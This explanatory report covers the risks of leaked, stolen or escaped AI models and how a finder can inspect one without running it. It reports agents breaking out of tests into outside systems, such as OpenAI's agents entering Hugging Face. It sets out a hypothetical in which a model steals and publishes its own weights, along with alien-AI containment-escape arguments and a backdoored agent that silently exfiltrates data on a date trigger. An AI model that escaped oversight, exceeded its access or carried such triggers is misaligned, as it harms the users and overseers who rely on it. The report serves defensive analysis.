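# What to do with a dangerous AI model you find, receive or leak

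## How a dangerous model comes into someone else's hands

An AI model is one or more files, and it can leave the organisation that made it in the same ways other files do. A thief can copy it, an employee or business partner can leak it, or a badly configured server can let strangers use it. Unlike other files, a model can also break out of the system meant to contain it if it is working as an agent, meaning a program that takes actions on computers to complete a task.

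In this report, a finder is a person or organisation that obtains a model, or gains access to one, without having built it or received it from someone entitled to provide it. The finder has to decide what to do with the model, usually knowing much less about it than its developer, the organisation that trained it.

### Weights, and what it takes to run them

The valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers produced in training that determine how the model turns an input into an output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading closed model, whose weights stay private, at hundreds of millions of dollars. The resulting file is small compared with the effort. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives a size of about one terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) for the top open-weight models, whose developers have published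 the weights for anyone to download.

Some models are bigger. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, gives their size as 1.56 terabytes. Leung, in *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3*, called it the largest open-weight model in the world at the time. The developer's Hugging Face page, *Kimi K3*, lists 2.8 trillion weights stored at four bits each, which comes to 1.4 terabytes. The rest is presumably scaling factors and parts kept at higher precision. Amazon's Ergo, with 1.1 trillion weights, takes up 626 gigabytes, 1.17 terabytes or 2.22 terabytes depending on how many bits the file uses for each weight, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. So "about a terabyte" is a fair estimate, give or take a factor of two. A portable drive holds that much, and a one-gigabit line moves all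 of Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours.

To run a model at a useful speed, someone who has the file normally also needs enough specialised processors (GPUs) to hold all the weights in memory at once, which is far more than a laptop can do. Running a model still takes far fewer GPUs than training one. Barnett's figures are 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train a frontier model and a single cluster of a few to run it. According to *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from the free model-running software project vLLM, the easiest setup for Kimi K3 is eight of Nvidia's B300 chips or eight of AMD's equivalent. Eight B300s fit in one server.

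A finder can also rent the server. The cloud company Hyperstack published the log of a run on 28 July 2026, the day after Kimi K3's release. Its engineers put the model on 32 rented chips of an older type that the official instructions did not list, and it was answering eleven minutes after the software started. The rental cost $64 an hour, or about $1,500 a day, for one working copy serving one user. Hyperstack sells those hours, so it had an incentive to make the job look easy. Serving a large public takes more hardware, and Moonshot recommends 64 or more processors for that, according to Northflank, another hosting firm. Kimi K3 also came with published instructions, whereas someone holding a stolen closed model might first have to work out its architecture and write software to run it. That would be a real obstacle for an amateur, though probably a minor one for a rival laboratory.

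A copy of a model's weights, run with the same software, is the same model on any machine. The developer still has the original and may never notice the copying. Returning a found model therefore doesn't settle the matter the way returning a lost painting would, because the finder has returned only one of an unknown number of copies. Barnett points out that ordinary training already spreads copies of the weights over many chips and saves intermediate versions along the way, and that nobody has found a way to prove to an outsider that every copy is gone.

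### Four things a finder may hold

People say that a model "got out" when they mean quite different things, and the finder's powers differ accordingly.

A finder who has the weights controls whether that copy ever runs, on what machine, with what internet access, and who else receives it. The finder has no control over other copies, and the developer can't do much about them either. A company that serves a model from its own machines can correct or withdraw it for every user at once. Bengio and colleagues note that once other people have their own copies, the company can no longer guarantee that anyone adopts its fixes.

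A finder may instead have only access to a model on someone else's servers, through a password, a key, or the address of a machine that requires neither. The finder controls only what they send and when they stop. This is the easiest kind of find to put right, because the weights stay on the servers and the operator can end the access by changing the key, provided somebody tells them about it.

Someone may also find an agent running on their own systems. They can cut the network connection, stop the process and preserve the logs. The weights will normally be on the machines of whoever operates the agent, so stopping the process ends one session but leaves the model unchanged. Other sessions may be running on other people's networks, where the finder can't see them.

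Finally, a finder may have only knowledge, such as a training method, a technique for removing a model's refusals, or a prompt that gets past its filters (a jailbreak). Nobody can return or delete knowledge. The finder can choose whom to tell, but cannot stop someone else from discovering the same thing.

These categories overlap, most clearly in distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it acquires some of the other's abilities. A company that distills a rival's model starts with only access to that model and ends up with weights of its own. In September 2026, the US agencies NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six China-based firms had distilled Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an industrial scale (eSecurity Planet, *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, 2026). Kimi K3 is itself alleged to have been trained this way. Shepard and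 Eastland, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei rejects open model ban but calls for testing*, report that the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios claimed to have evidence against its developer, Moonshot, and that China denies its developers have used distillation unfairly.

### The routes that have occurred

Theft of weights gets the most attention but is the least publicly documented. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented case as of December 2025. The public record had hardly changed by the autumn of 2026. Alper's Reuters report from about 1 October, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, contrasts the many reported cases of distillation with the few known cases of stolen weights. It covers letters from Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the US House of Representatives' committee on China, to the heads of OpenAI,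 Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Khanna asked the companies for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile party to access their weights illegally, and for an account of their defences.

The short list is not very reassuring. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft can go unnoticed, and a company that discovers one has commercial reasons to keep quiet. Khanna was asking for the information that would show whether the public record is complete. The defences are also not strong enough to assume they have always held. ProtoThema's *No one is safe* (2026) relays a Financial Times report of security assessments that rated OpenAI and Anthropic as still vulnerable to espionage by technically advanced states. Theft of frontier weights therefore seems feasible for some attackers, and the public does not know how often it has happened.

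Leaks by people who had legitimate access to the weights are better documented. Meta's LLaMA leaked this way in 2023, after the company had shared it with researchers.

Misconfigured or stolen access is by far the most common route, and it is exploited every day. The security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (2026) reports that the decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them probing for open models, trying stolen keys or looking for exposed configuration files. The operators of one attack tool sent the decoy their entire set of instructions, expecting the model to plan break-ins for them. Usual targets include model servers that are open by default and test systems that someone set up in a hurry.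 Outsiders also got into a restricted frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, in 2026.

Models have also escaped, in the sense that agents have acted in systems they weren't authorised to enter. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face called the event "very weird and unprecedented" in CBS News' *CEO of AI firm Hugging Face calls last month's hack by OpenAI* (2026). According to Alper, Anthropic has also reported that its agents hacked outside systems, and Meta and Google say they have seen similar behaviour. It would be much more serious if a model copied its own weights out of the developer's data centre and kept running elsewhere, but there seems to be no public record of this happening.

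### A hypothetical: the model that publishes itself

Size may be part of the reason. The software engineer Goedecke observes in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* that the escaping AIs in older stories were small enough to hide on hacked home computers. He guesses that a model like Claude Mythos needs twenty or thirty B300 GPUs. Few data centres could house it, and someone would notice millions of dollars' worth of hardware doing unexplained work.

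Goedecke then describes a way round this, in which a copy of a model being tested in a laboratory concludes that it would be better off outside. It obtains its own weights, perhaps by hacking the internal network, then uploads them and announces a new open-weight model from a laboratory that does not exist, possibly with a website and a social media account to support the story. Because the model is good, hosting companies compete to offer it and customers connect it to their own tools. The model no longer has to hide itself or steal hardware, since other people are paying to run it. The real developer would probably soon recognise the technical details, but by then the copies would be widespread.

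No one has reported such a case. Goedecke admits that the second step is the hard one, because laboratories guard their weights closely and copying out a terabyte creates a lot of network traffic. He answers the objection that models don't want anything by arguing that current models already have something like a stable personality, and that a model merely playing the part of a self-interested agent would produce the same result. That seems right, but it leaves open how likely the behaviour is.

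The later steps are easier to believe. When Moonshot published Kimi K3, Willison found seven companies already selling access to it. Moonshot was a known firm that had promised the release weeks earlier, so hosts had time to prepare and some reason to trust it. They would be more suspicious of an unknown publisher, but how much more is unclear, since Goedecke recalls that DeepSeek was relatively obscure before its first open-weight release.

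The scenario is useful even to someone who doesn't believe the model would have such motives, because a human thief could launder stolen weights the same way. In either case, the hosting companies and everyone who downloads the file become finders without knowing it. Hosting sites could take the model down. Bengio and colleagues think such removals stop many casual users, but a determined person would find another copy.

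### What makes a found model dangerous

A model can do harm through what people do with it. Cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons are the standard examples. This is the danger that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has in mind when he argues that open-weight models carry greater risks because it is hard to put guardrails on them or monitor their use. (Amodei sells closed models, and his critics say so, but the point about monitoring is not seriously in dispute.)

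A dangerous model can also do harm by acting on its own, as the agents that broke into outside systems did. The extreme case is a model that can acquire computing power, copy itself to new servers and resist being shut down. Barnett points out that a model could have all these abilities and still be too weak to cause large-scale harm.

The third source of danger arises only when a model leaves its developer's servers, because some of its safeguards stay behind. Training teaches the model to refuse certain requests, and those refusals are stored in the weights, so they travel with the file. The developer's filters on inputs and outputs, its monitoring and its power to ban accounts do not. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), a Russian news item, reports that the French developer Mistral warned users of this when it released Mistral Large 4, saying that anyone who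 runs the model on their own machines must supply their own protections. By Mistral's figures, the model refuses an average of 96.6% of harmful requests across three standard tests, but that figure applies to the model as released, and a malicious user can retrain an open-weight model to undo its refusals.

A stolen closed model is the worst case. Bengio and colleagues observe that it would pose the risks of an open-weight model, potentially without any of the mitigations, and that closed models are on average more capable. An open-weight developer knows that strangers will have the file and can prepare for it, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data, but the developer of a closed model may have relied on safeguards that run on its servers and aren't part of the file. A thief also has no reputation or business to protect. A finder's experience of the public product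 is therefore a poor guide to the file, which may readily do what the product blocks.

Barnett's broader definition of "catastrophically dangerous" covers models that can cause catastrophic harm directly, models that can substantially help to build such models, and models that someone could modify into either. Including this last group means that a finder can't rule out danger because a model behaves well today. It also makes the category very wide, and Barnett concedes that nobody yet knows how to measure whether a given system is capable enough to set off the development of catastrophically harmful models. A finder with an unlabelled file will therefore often have to act before knowing whether it is dangerous.

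### Five decisions

The finder first has to decide whether to run the model, since a model file does nothing until someone runs it. If the model is already running, or came with a message, the finder also has to decide whether to reply. The next decision is whether to keep the copy, return it or destroy it, and how to secure it if they keep it. The finder then chooses whom to tell and, finally, whether to publish the model or the news of it. They may have to start reporting before they have settled the earlier questions, particularly if an agent is active. Publishing can nearly always wait, and should, because nobody can recall weights once they are public.

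There appears to be no general code for people who find a dangerous model. Bengio and colleagues discuss the security of weights as a matter for developers and governments, and set out no duties there for someone who finds a copy. Their report avoids policy recommendations on principle, though, so the omission is weak evidence. A finder has to piece the rules together from laws written for other purposes, AI companies' policies, a handful of incidents and the practices of older fields. The only fully worked-out proposal comes from the search for alien signals.

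## The argument for never running a program from an unknown sender

The search for extraterrestrial intelligence (SETI) consists mostly of listening for radio signals and looking for other traces of alien technology. A few of the people who think about it have asked whether the finders of a signal containing software should run it, given that they wouldn't know who wrote it or why. *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI*, a 2018 paper by Alexey Turchin, gives the fullest answer and argues that nobody should. Turchin works for a life-extension foundation in Moscow. His rules are one author's proposal, and no organisation seems to have adopted them.

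### From signal to running program

Turchin imagines an attack that starts with a beacon, an object that astronomers would notice from very far away and recognise as artificial. Near the beacon, a weaker transmitter repeats a long message. The message opens with pictures, since any species that can build a radio receiver can probably see. Pictures of electrical components, each next to a symbol, teach the recipients a notation. The sender then uses that notation to draw the circuit of a very simple computer, and transmits a program for it.

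The computer can be simple because even a minimal general-purpose design, the Turing machine, can carry out any program given enough time. Nobody on Earth would need to build one, because programmers could imitate it on an ordinary computer. The program does have to be small. Turchin assumes about 100 bits a second, enough for a gigabit or so in a year, and a "seed" AI that improves itself once it starts. Today's models are nothing like that small. At his rate, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would take nearly 4,000 years to arrive. (At the 100,000 bits a second that the physicist Richard Carrigan assumed, they would take four.)

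The program does no harm until someone runs it, so the senders would have to persuade the receivers to do so. Turchin describes four ways they might try. They might offer the program as a gift that will solve medical and energy problems. They might promise whoever runs it power over everyone else who received the message, which would start a race. They might warn of an enemy and invite humanity into an alliance that requires building some installation. Or they might present the computer as equipment for joining a galactic internet. He admits that any of these offers could be genuine, but the receivers would have no way to tell.

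Once running, the AI would deceive its keepers, reach the internet, earn money and hire people who don't know who they are working for. Eventually it would turn the solar system into a transmitter for more copies of the message. Turchin therefore expects dangerous signals to be common among any signals that exist. He estimates that humanity spends about a hundred-millionth of its resources on messages to aliens, while a captured civilisation would spend most of its energy on them. By his estimate, one captured civilisation would send as much as ten million healthy ones.

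The reasoning is reasonable given its assumptions, but one of them is that the attack has already worked somewhere, and nobody has evidence of that. Another is that civilisations are too far apart to visit each other. Turchin concedes that the attack would be useless if ships could travel at nearly the speed of light, because the aliens would then arrive together with the news of them. He considers the risk minor because the necessary conditions are improbable, but he still wants precautions because the loss could be human extinction.

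### Turchin's rules

Turchin wrote his rules as additions to SETI researchers' existing protocol. The central ones are that no one should follow any instructions in a message, or run a program or build a machine that it describes. These rules make no exception for careful people or isolated laboratories.

Turchin doesn't expect everyone to obey the rule against running such a program, and most of his other rules exist for that reason. The finders would tell only a small group of trustees where the signal comes from, because a private dish one to three metres across might be enough to receive a strong signal once its owner knows where to point it. They would not publish the full message, give it to other scientific institutions or store it on a computer with an internet connection. Turchin would like them to keep even the signal's existence secret. He compares it to the atomic bomb, whose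 biggest secret was that such a bomb was possible. If the news got out anyway, an international agreement would ban further downloads and even ownership of suitable receivers, and a satellite would jam the signal.

Turchin would also postpone the search until humanity has its own superintelligent AI, which could check alien programs much as antivirus software checks files, or at least until people better understand what AI can do. Alexander Panov, who commented on the paper, told him that a postponement wouldn't last and that a single controlled international programme would work better, so Turchin offers one central institution as an alternative. He also acknowledges that an AI built on Earth might lose to an alien one with a head start of millions of years.

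### What the astronomers agreed instead

The SETI community has instead adopted a voluntary professional code with no legal force. Its main code of conduct is the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, dated 1 June 2026, which replaced a 2010 version. *SETI Post-Detection Protocols* (Garrett, Denning and colleagues, 2025) explains that the drafting group decided against asking institutions to sign it.

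Under the International Academy of Astronautics' declaration, discoverers first verify a candidate signal, ideally with the help of other observatories, and need not tell the public while they do. Once they have confirmed it, they should promptly give a full account to the UN Secretary-General, other scientists and the general public, including the underlying data and "any detected information content". They should also store all the data in at least two repositories in different places, in a form that other scientists can use. Discoverers who received a program and followed the declaration exactly would therefore publish it.

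The declaration asks SETI researchers to cooperate in consultations on whether to respond, held through the United Nations and similar bodies, and to send no reply until those consultations are over. This no-reply rule dates from the original 1989 declaration but was still disputed during the revision. Garrett and colleagues report that an October 2024 draft had stronger wording than the 2010 text, and that the drafters offered a softer alternative in August 2025 before settling on the present version.

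According to the press release for the International Academy of Astronautics' *Declaration of Principles Concerning the Conduct of the Astronomy-based Search* (2026), more than 350 researchers and practitioners were involved in the update. Garrett and colleagues, who ran the consultation, report that they invited over 350 people to comment on the August draft and that only 30 filled in the main form. Most of those who rated the draft liked it, but their approval is weak evidence that the field as a whole has weighed the danger of a hostile program and dismissed it.

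The declaration has no rule about running programs. Cooper and Ejaz (2026), in *Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse*, discussed this with Michael Garrett, who led the revision. He called the concern legitimate and acknowledged that the new text doesn't explicitly cover it, but thought the clause on safe and secure data storage would reduce the risk indirectly. The clause can't reduce the risk much, because it also asks for several copies and access for other scientists. Such storage protects data from loss and tampering, but Turchin wants to prevent access to it.

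Still, there are decent reasons for openness. Astronomers can't verify a signal without involving other observatories, and anyone with a good enough dish can receive a signal that repeats. Cooper and Ejaz worry more about a government hoarding a message than about the message itself, and would like several observatories around the world to receive it so that no country could keep it to itself. If secrecy fails in most places, Turchin's rules could leave the program with whichever government is best at keeping secrets.

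The no-reply rule does not adequately cover received programs. A reply to a distant star takes years or centuries to arrive, so delaying it for consultation does little harm, but a program can act as soon as someone starts it. Talking to a downloaded alien AI in a laboratory would arguably not count as a reply to the senders, since nothing would leave Earth.

### Whether anyone can make a message safe

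A milder rule would be to clean the message before using it. Carrigan, who worked at the Fermi National Accelerator Laboratory, suggested this in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004). He was thinking partly of something like a computer virus that would infect machines as they processed the signal. Critics objected that alien programmers couldn't know how our machines work.

Marcus Leech, a Canadian computer security specialist, estimated the odds of such an attack in *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, a rebuttal publicised by the SETI League (2005), an organisation of amateur searchers. He assumed that the aliens would correctly guess, among other things, that our computers use binary numbers, eight-bit bytes and 32-bit addresses. They would still have to guess how the receiving program arranges its memory (one chance in 10⁸) and which address to overwrite (one in 10⁹). A single attempt would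 have one chance in 10¹⁷ of taking control of the program, and sending every combination would take about 80 million years. The bytes they sent would also have to be a working virus for a machine they had never seen, and Leech put the odds of all this at one in 10²⁰⁰⁸. (He overcounts the possible 800-byte sequences, of which there are about 10¹⁹²⁷ and not 10²⁰⁰⁰, but the corrected odds are still negligible.) The SETI researcher Andrew Siemion told Gizmodo that aliens who knew our software that well would do better to attack satellite stations or mobile phones.

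This answers the worry about a virus, but Turchin's program comes with instructions and needs no flaw in anyone's computer. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006), a blog post about Carrigan's second paper, pointed out that a virus has to exploit a weakness in a particular machine, while a Trojan horse only has to persuade its victims to let it in. Carrigan had by then noted that a message can easily be so large that its purpose would not be apparent, which applies to both.

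Hippke and Learned (2018) argue in *Interstellar Communication. IX. Message Decontamination Is Impossible* that nobody can be certain that a complicated message has been made safe. People can print a simple picture or a plain text and study it on paper, where only its meaning can hurt them. A long message full of diagrams and equations requires a computer. If the senders compressed it, the receivers must run billions of steps of alien decompression code before they can read anything. Reading such a message therefore involves running part of it, so the non-execution rule doesn't separate the two as clearly as it suggests.

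Hippke and Learned also doubt that isolation would work. They imagine an alien AI that talks to researchers from a computer on the Moon, surrounded by remotely controlled fusion bombs. The AI could offer a cure for cancer in return for ten per cent more computing power, or make a private offer to a guard whose daughter is dying. Because there is some chance of escape in every period, they conclude that the AI will eventually get out. That follows only if the experiment goes on indefinitely and the chance of escape doesn't dwindle. At a steady one in a thousand per year, the total chance of escape would take almost 700 years to reach 50 per cent, and the researchers could end the experiment long before that. But one in a thousand is an invented figure, and real containment has been less reliable, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

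Hippke and Learned still "strongly encourage" people to read an incoming message, because they think the risk is very small and the possible benefit very large. In Universe Today's *If We Receive a Message From Aliens, Should We Delete it*, Hippke calls it overwhelmingly likely that a message would be positive, but compares the choice to a gamble with a 99% chance of curing every disease and a 1% chance of killing you. Many people might take that gamble for themselves, but here the 1% would apply to everyone. Seth Shostak, another SETI researcher, told Turchin that he knew of the risk and did not consider it serious. Garrett doesn't consider SETI dangerous either, though he told Cooper and Ejaz that even a quarantined program from a very advanced civilisation might find some connection to the outside. Neither side has a real estimate of the risk from a program that people run willingly, so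 their disagreement rests on guesses about the intentions of unknown senders.

### The arithmetic of many holders

The chance that someone runs the program depends heavily on how many people have it. If n people each have a copy and each independently runs it with probability p, the chance that they all refrain is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one runs it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Chance that each holder runs it | 10 holders | 100 holders | 1,000 holders |
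|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | practically certain |

When the chance that at least one holder gives in is small, it is close to n times p, so halving the number of holders lowers it about as much as halving each holder's chance of giving in. Turchin wants a ban on running the program because it reduces p, and secrecy because it limits n. With 100 holders, keeping the total chance below 5% would require each to have less than about one chance in 2,000 of giving in. He expects a published message to reach tens of thousands of people. With 10,000 holders, even one chance in 10,000 each gives a total chance of 63%.

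Real holders do not decide independently. If they all listen to the same experts, they will tend to refrain together or run the program together, which makes the chance that at least one runs it lower than the formula gives. Rivalry raises that chance, because a country that suspects another of running the program has a new reason to run it too. Holders also differ in temperament, and a few reckless ones can account for most of the chance that someone runs it.

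Even well-meaning and sensible holders may not bring p close to zero. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Suppose several people can each do something that affects everyone. Each cares only about the common good and acts if their own estimate of the action's value is positive, but all the estimates contain some error. When the action is in fact harmful, the person with the most favourable error decides for the whole group, a problem the paper calls the unilateralist's curse. The larger the group, the larger that error is likely to be.

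In their model the action has a true value V, and each person sees V plus a random error. Let F(x) be the probability that an error is smaller than x. Each person mistakes a harmful action for a good one with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and the chance that at least one of n people does so is again 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If V is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each person makes this mistake about 16% of the time. The chance that someone acts is about 50% with four people and 82% with ten, even though nobody in the example is greedy or careless.

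The remedy is for everyone to be more reluctant to act than their own estimate seems to justify. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, where true values also vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, two people should each act only if their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four people only if it exceeds 1. Since few people can do such calculations for real decisions, the paper also offers simpler ways to follow what it calls the principle of conformity. People can pool their information, defer to an institution with authority over the matter, or hold a vote. If they can't communicate, they can ask themselves how a vote would go. This suits a finder who doesn't know who else has a copy, or who would spread the danger by asking around.

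People who defied their peers have sometimes been right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. They suggest that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the imaginary vote could include outsiders. The Ellsberg case is a stronger objection to the secrecy Turchin recommends than to his ban on running the program, because a finder who wants to warn the public can do so without running it.

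The astronomers' declaration follows the principle of conformity for replies, since it refers the decision to bodies that represent many countries. It has the opposite effect for programs, because publishing a program gives it to more people, each of whom then decides alone whether to run it.

### When running the program might be the better bet

Turchin allows one exception. Suppose humanity has only a 1% chance of surviving without help, and an alien program has a 50% chance of saving it and a 50% chance of destroying it. Running the program then raises the chance of survival from 1% to 50%. But the gamble improves the odds only if the program's chance of saving humanity is higher than humanity's chance of surviving without it. If humanity has a 90% chance without the program, running it cuts that to 50% and makes extinction five times as likely.

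Even then, the holders can seal the program, study it and decide later whether to run it. Suppose that study would eventually reveal whether the program is friendly, that humanity has a 90% chance of lasting until then, and that its overall chance of survival without the program is 40%. Running the program at once gives a 50% chance of survival. Waiting gives 65%, with 45% from the cases where the program proves friendly and people are still there to run it, and 20% from the cases where it proves hostile and they survive without it. If the chance of survival without the program is instead Turchin's baseline of 1%, waiting gives 45.5%, a little worse than running it at once. On these assumptions, running it at once is better only if the chance of surviving without the program is smaller than the chance that disaster strikes before the study ends, which is 10% here. This generously assumes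 a perfectly reliable study, and a less reliable one would make waiting less valuable.

A bigger difficulty is that the sender can influence both estimates. A warning about an enemy civilisation lowers the receivers' estimate of their own chances, and a promise of cures raises their estimate of the program. Both are among Turchin's own examples of bait, and a competent attacker would design a message to fit his exception. If many people held the program, the one who was gloomiest about the world and most hopeful about the program would be the first to invoke the exception. If the exception exists at all, a single body should decide for everyone when it applies, using evidence that did not come with the message.

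### What carries over to a leaked model

The same arithmetic applies to a model leaked from a company, though such a model is much less mysterious. A finder who passes on a copy adds a holder and can't reliably remove one later. Turchin's program would run on almost anything, but the largest models need hardware that limits how many people could run them. That protection is weaker for smaller models.

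A leaked model's abilities are enough to tempt people to run it, even without an accompanying message. The closest match to the alien scenario is Goedecke's hypothetical model that publishes itself, since its users would also be running a useful program from an unknown sender. As in the alien scenario, a company that thinks a rival is already running the file will find it harder to leave its own copy alone.

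In other respects the finder of a company's model is better off. The developer has normally run it many times, so the finder would not be the first to test whether it immediately does something terrible, though they might be the first to run it without the developer's filters and monitoring. There is also no reason to think that a leaked model reached the finder because it is good at getting strangers to spread it, as Turchin supposes of alien signals. And his exception will hardly ever apply, because someone who needs a powerful model can usually rent a comparable one from a company entitled to sell access to it.

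The file will usually be in a known format, so the finder can examine a good deal of it without running the model. But a known format also removes the protection that Leech calculated. Anyone who tampered with the file before it reached the finder knows what computers and software people use, so ordinary malware in the download is a realistic danger even before anyone runs the model.

The finder of a model also often knows who made it, and can ask the developer whether the file is genuine and what it can do. Astronomers could not expect an answer from the senders of their program within their lifetimes. The finder can therefore treat the ban on running the model as provisional, lasting at least until someone who knows the model has answered. If nobody can identify the maker, or the name on the file turns out to be false, the finder is much closer to the astronomers' position, and the case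 for an outright ban is stronger.

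## What can be learned without running the model, and when running it is justified

Running a found model carries three risks. Loading the file can start ordinary malware hidden inside it. The model may have learned to misbehave whenever its input contains a particular phrase. If the model has tools, such as a web browser or a command line, it can also act on other people's systems. Malware is the risk most likely to affect careful people, because opening the file to inspect it may be enough to start the malware.

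### Loading, triggers and tools

Many model files use pickle, the standard way of saving objects in the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved object. Loading the file runs those instructions, and some of them can call almost any function on the computer. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) compares a harmless file with one that has an extra command at the front, which deletes every file on the computer that loads it. Several other common formats, including ONNX and H5, have the same weakness.

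Hugging Face introduced a safer format, safetensors, in 2022. A safetensors file opens with a short header giving the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the rest is numbers. The format has no place for instructions, so reading the file can't run any. Only 6.6% of models have adopted it, according to *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026), but well-known models seem to use it much more often. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) describes a tool for tracing where a model came from. Only four of the 41 base models intended for its index had to be left out because they came solely in an older PyTorch format.

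A model in a safe file format can still come with Python scripts that run during loading. A finder can read these scripts in a text editor but shouldn't let them run. Malware scanners help, and one scan described in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* found 91 malicious models. But attackers know how to get past scanners, so a pickle file may be unsafe to load even after a clean scan. *PickleBall* (2025) offers a loader that accepts only approved instructions. A finder without the expertise to use such a loader shouldn't load a pickle file.

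Malware scanners can't detect a trained-in trigger, also known as a backdoor. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a poisoned model contains no malicious code. The model learned a conditional rule during training, and that rule is spread through the same numbers as everything else it learned.

A trigger is much more serious when the model has tools. *SilentCall* (2026) trained an open-weight agent on pairs of conversations that were identical except that the poisoned copy carried a 2026 date and ended with an extra tool call that sent data to an outsider. The trained agent gave the user the same reply whether or not the trigger was present, so reading only the replies would not have revealed the problem. A model with no tools can only produce text, so much of this risk depends on what the finder connects it to.

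### Reading the file

Static inspection avoids all three risks if the finder reads the files as data and doesn't open them in software that loads models. The finder can sensibly start with the hash, a short code computed from a file's contents. Changing a single bit of the file changes the hash. If the hash matches one that a developer has published for an open-weight model, the file is an exact copy of a file anyone can download, and the finder can stop worrying about a leak.

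If the hash matches nothing, the finder has learned very little, since saving the weights at a different precision changes the hash. The finder can still send the hash to the suspected developer, who can check it against its own copies without anyone sending the model. A match would also show that nobody has altered the file since it left the developer, which rules out malware or triggers added later.

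The next thing to read is the header, which lists the name and dimensions of each block of weights. A block of 4,096 by 4,096 contains about 16.8 million weights, and adding up the blocks gives the total number of weights in the model. Multiplying that total by the number of bytes per weight should give the size of the file. If it doesn't, pieces are missing or someone has added something. The block names usually show how many layers the model has and whether it handles images or sound as well as text.

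A small configuration file normally lists the same facts, along with the model's name and the longest input it accepts. Anyone can edit that file, so the name may be false. The architecture is harder to fake because the shapes of the blocks must match it. The tokenizer, the list of word pieces (tokens) that the model reads and writes, is another clue because developers often reuse one across several models. By this point the finder also knows roughly what hardware the model needs, and so who else could run a copy.

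### Tracing where the weights came from

Fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model, usually changes the model's weights very little. Two models trained separately start from different random numbers and end up with unrelated weights, even if they have the same design. Comparing the weights in a file with those of a known model can therefore show whether the file was derived from that model.

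Many comparison methods break the non-execution rule. Of the seven listed in *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026), five involve sending the model prompts or passing text through it. The method that Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *AWM* uses only the weights, and takes under 30 seconds on a gaming graphics card. To compare a suspect file with Llama 2 7B, a model published by Meta, it goes through these steps:

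1. Take each model's embedding table, which has a row for every token and a column for every internal dimension. Keep only the rows for tokens that both models share.
2. Match the columns. The two models may have the same columns in a different order or with opposite signs, so the program measures how similar each column in one table is to each column in the other. It then picks the pairing with the highest total similarity.
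3. Apply the same reordering to two matrices in every layer, Q and K, which help determine how much the model draws on each earlier word.
4. For each pair of matrices X and Y, compute XXᵀ and YYᵀ. These are tables of how similar each row is to the other rows of its own matrix. Then score how well the two tables agree. Rotating X by an orthogonal matrix U makes no difference, because (XU)(XU)ᵀ = XUUᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ.
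5. Average the scores over both matrices and all L layers, so that similarity = (1/2L) Σ (|s_Q| + |s_K|).

The results for four models show how wide the gap usually is.

| Model compared with Llama 2 7B | Relation to it | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | fine-tuned from it | 99.95% |
| Llama 2 ko 7B | trained further from it | 96.79% |
| LLaMA 7B | Meta's earlier model, trained separately | 0.81% |
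| Mistral 7B | another company's model | 0.63% |

Mistral's score of 0.63% is in the range expected for an unrelated model. Across 45 pairs of unrelated models of this size, the average score was 0.49% and the highest was 1.5%. The earlier LLaMA's score shows that having the same maker and a similar design doesn't produce a false match.

In the full test, Zeng and colleagues separated 60 derived pairs from 90 unrelated ones without a mistake. The margin was thin in the worst case, a model of about a billion weights cut down from Llama 3 8B. Its similarity was only about 3.8%, which is 12 standard deviations above the unrelated average. A score of 3% or 4% therefore does not show that two models are unrelated.

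Bin Adil and Aamir's tool is easier to use. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes of a model that might fill 15 gigabytes, takes about two minutes on a laptop, and combines four kinds of comparison into a probability. In the main test, it picked the right parent for all 13 derived models and raised no false alarms in 107 comparisons of unrelated models. The real false-alarm rate could still be nearly 3%, or higher, because many of the comparisons involve the same models.

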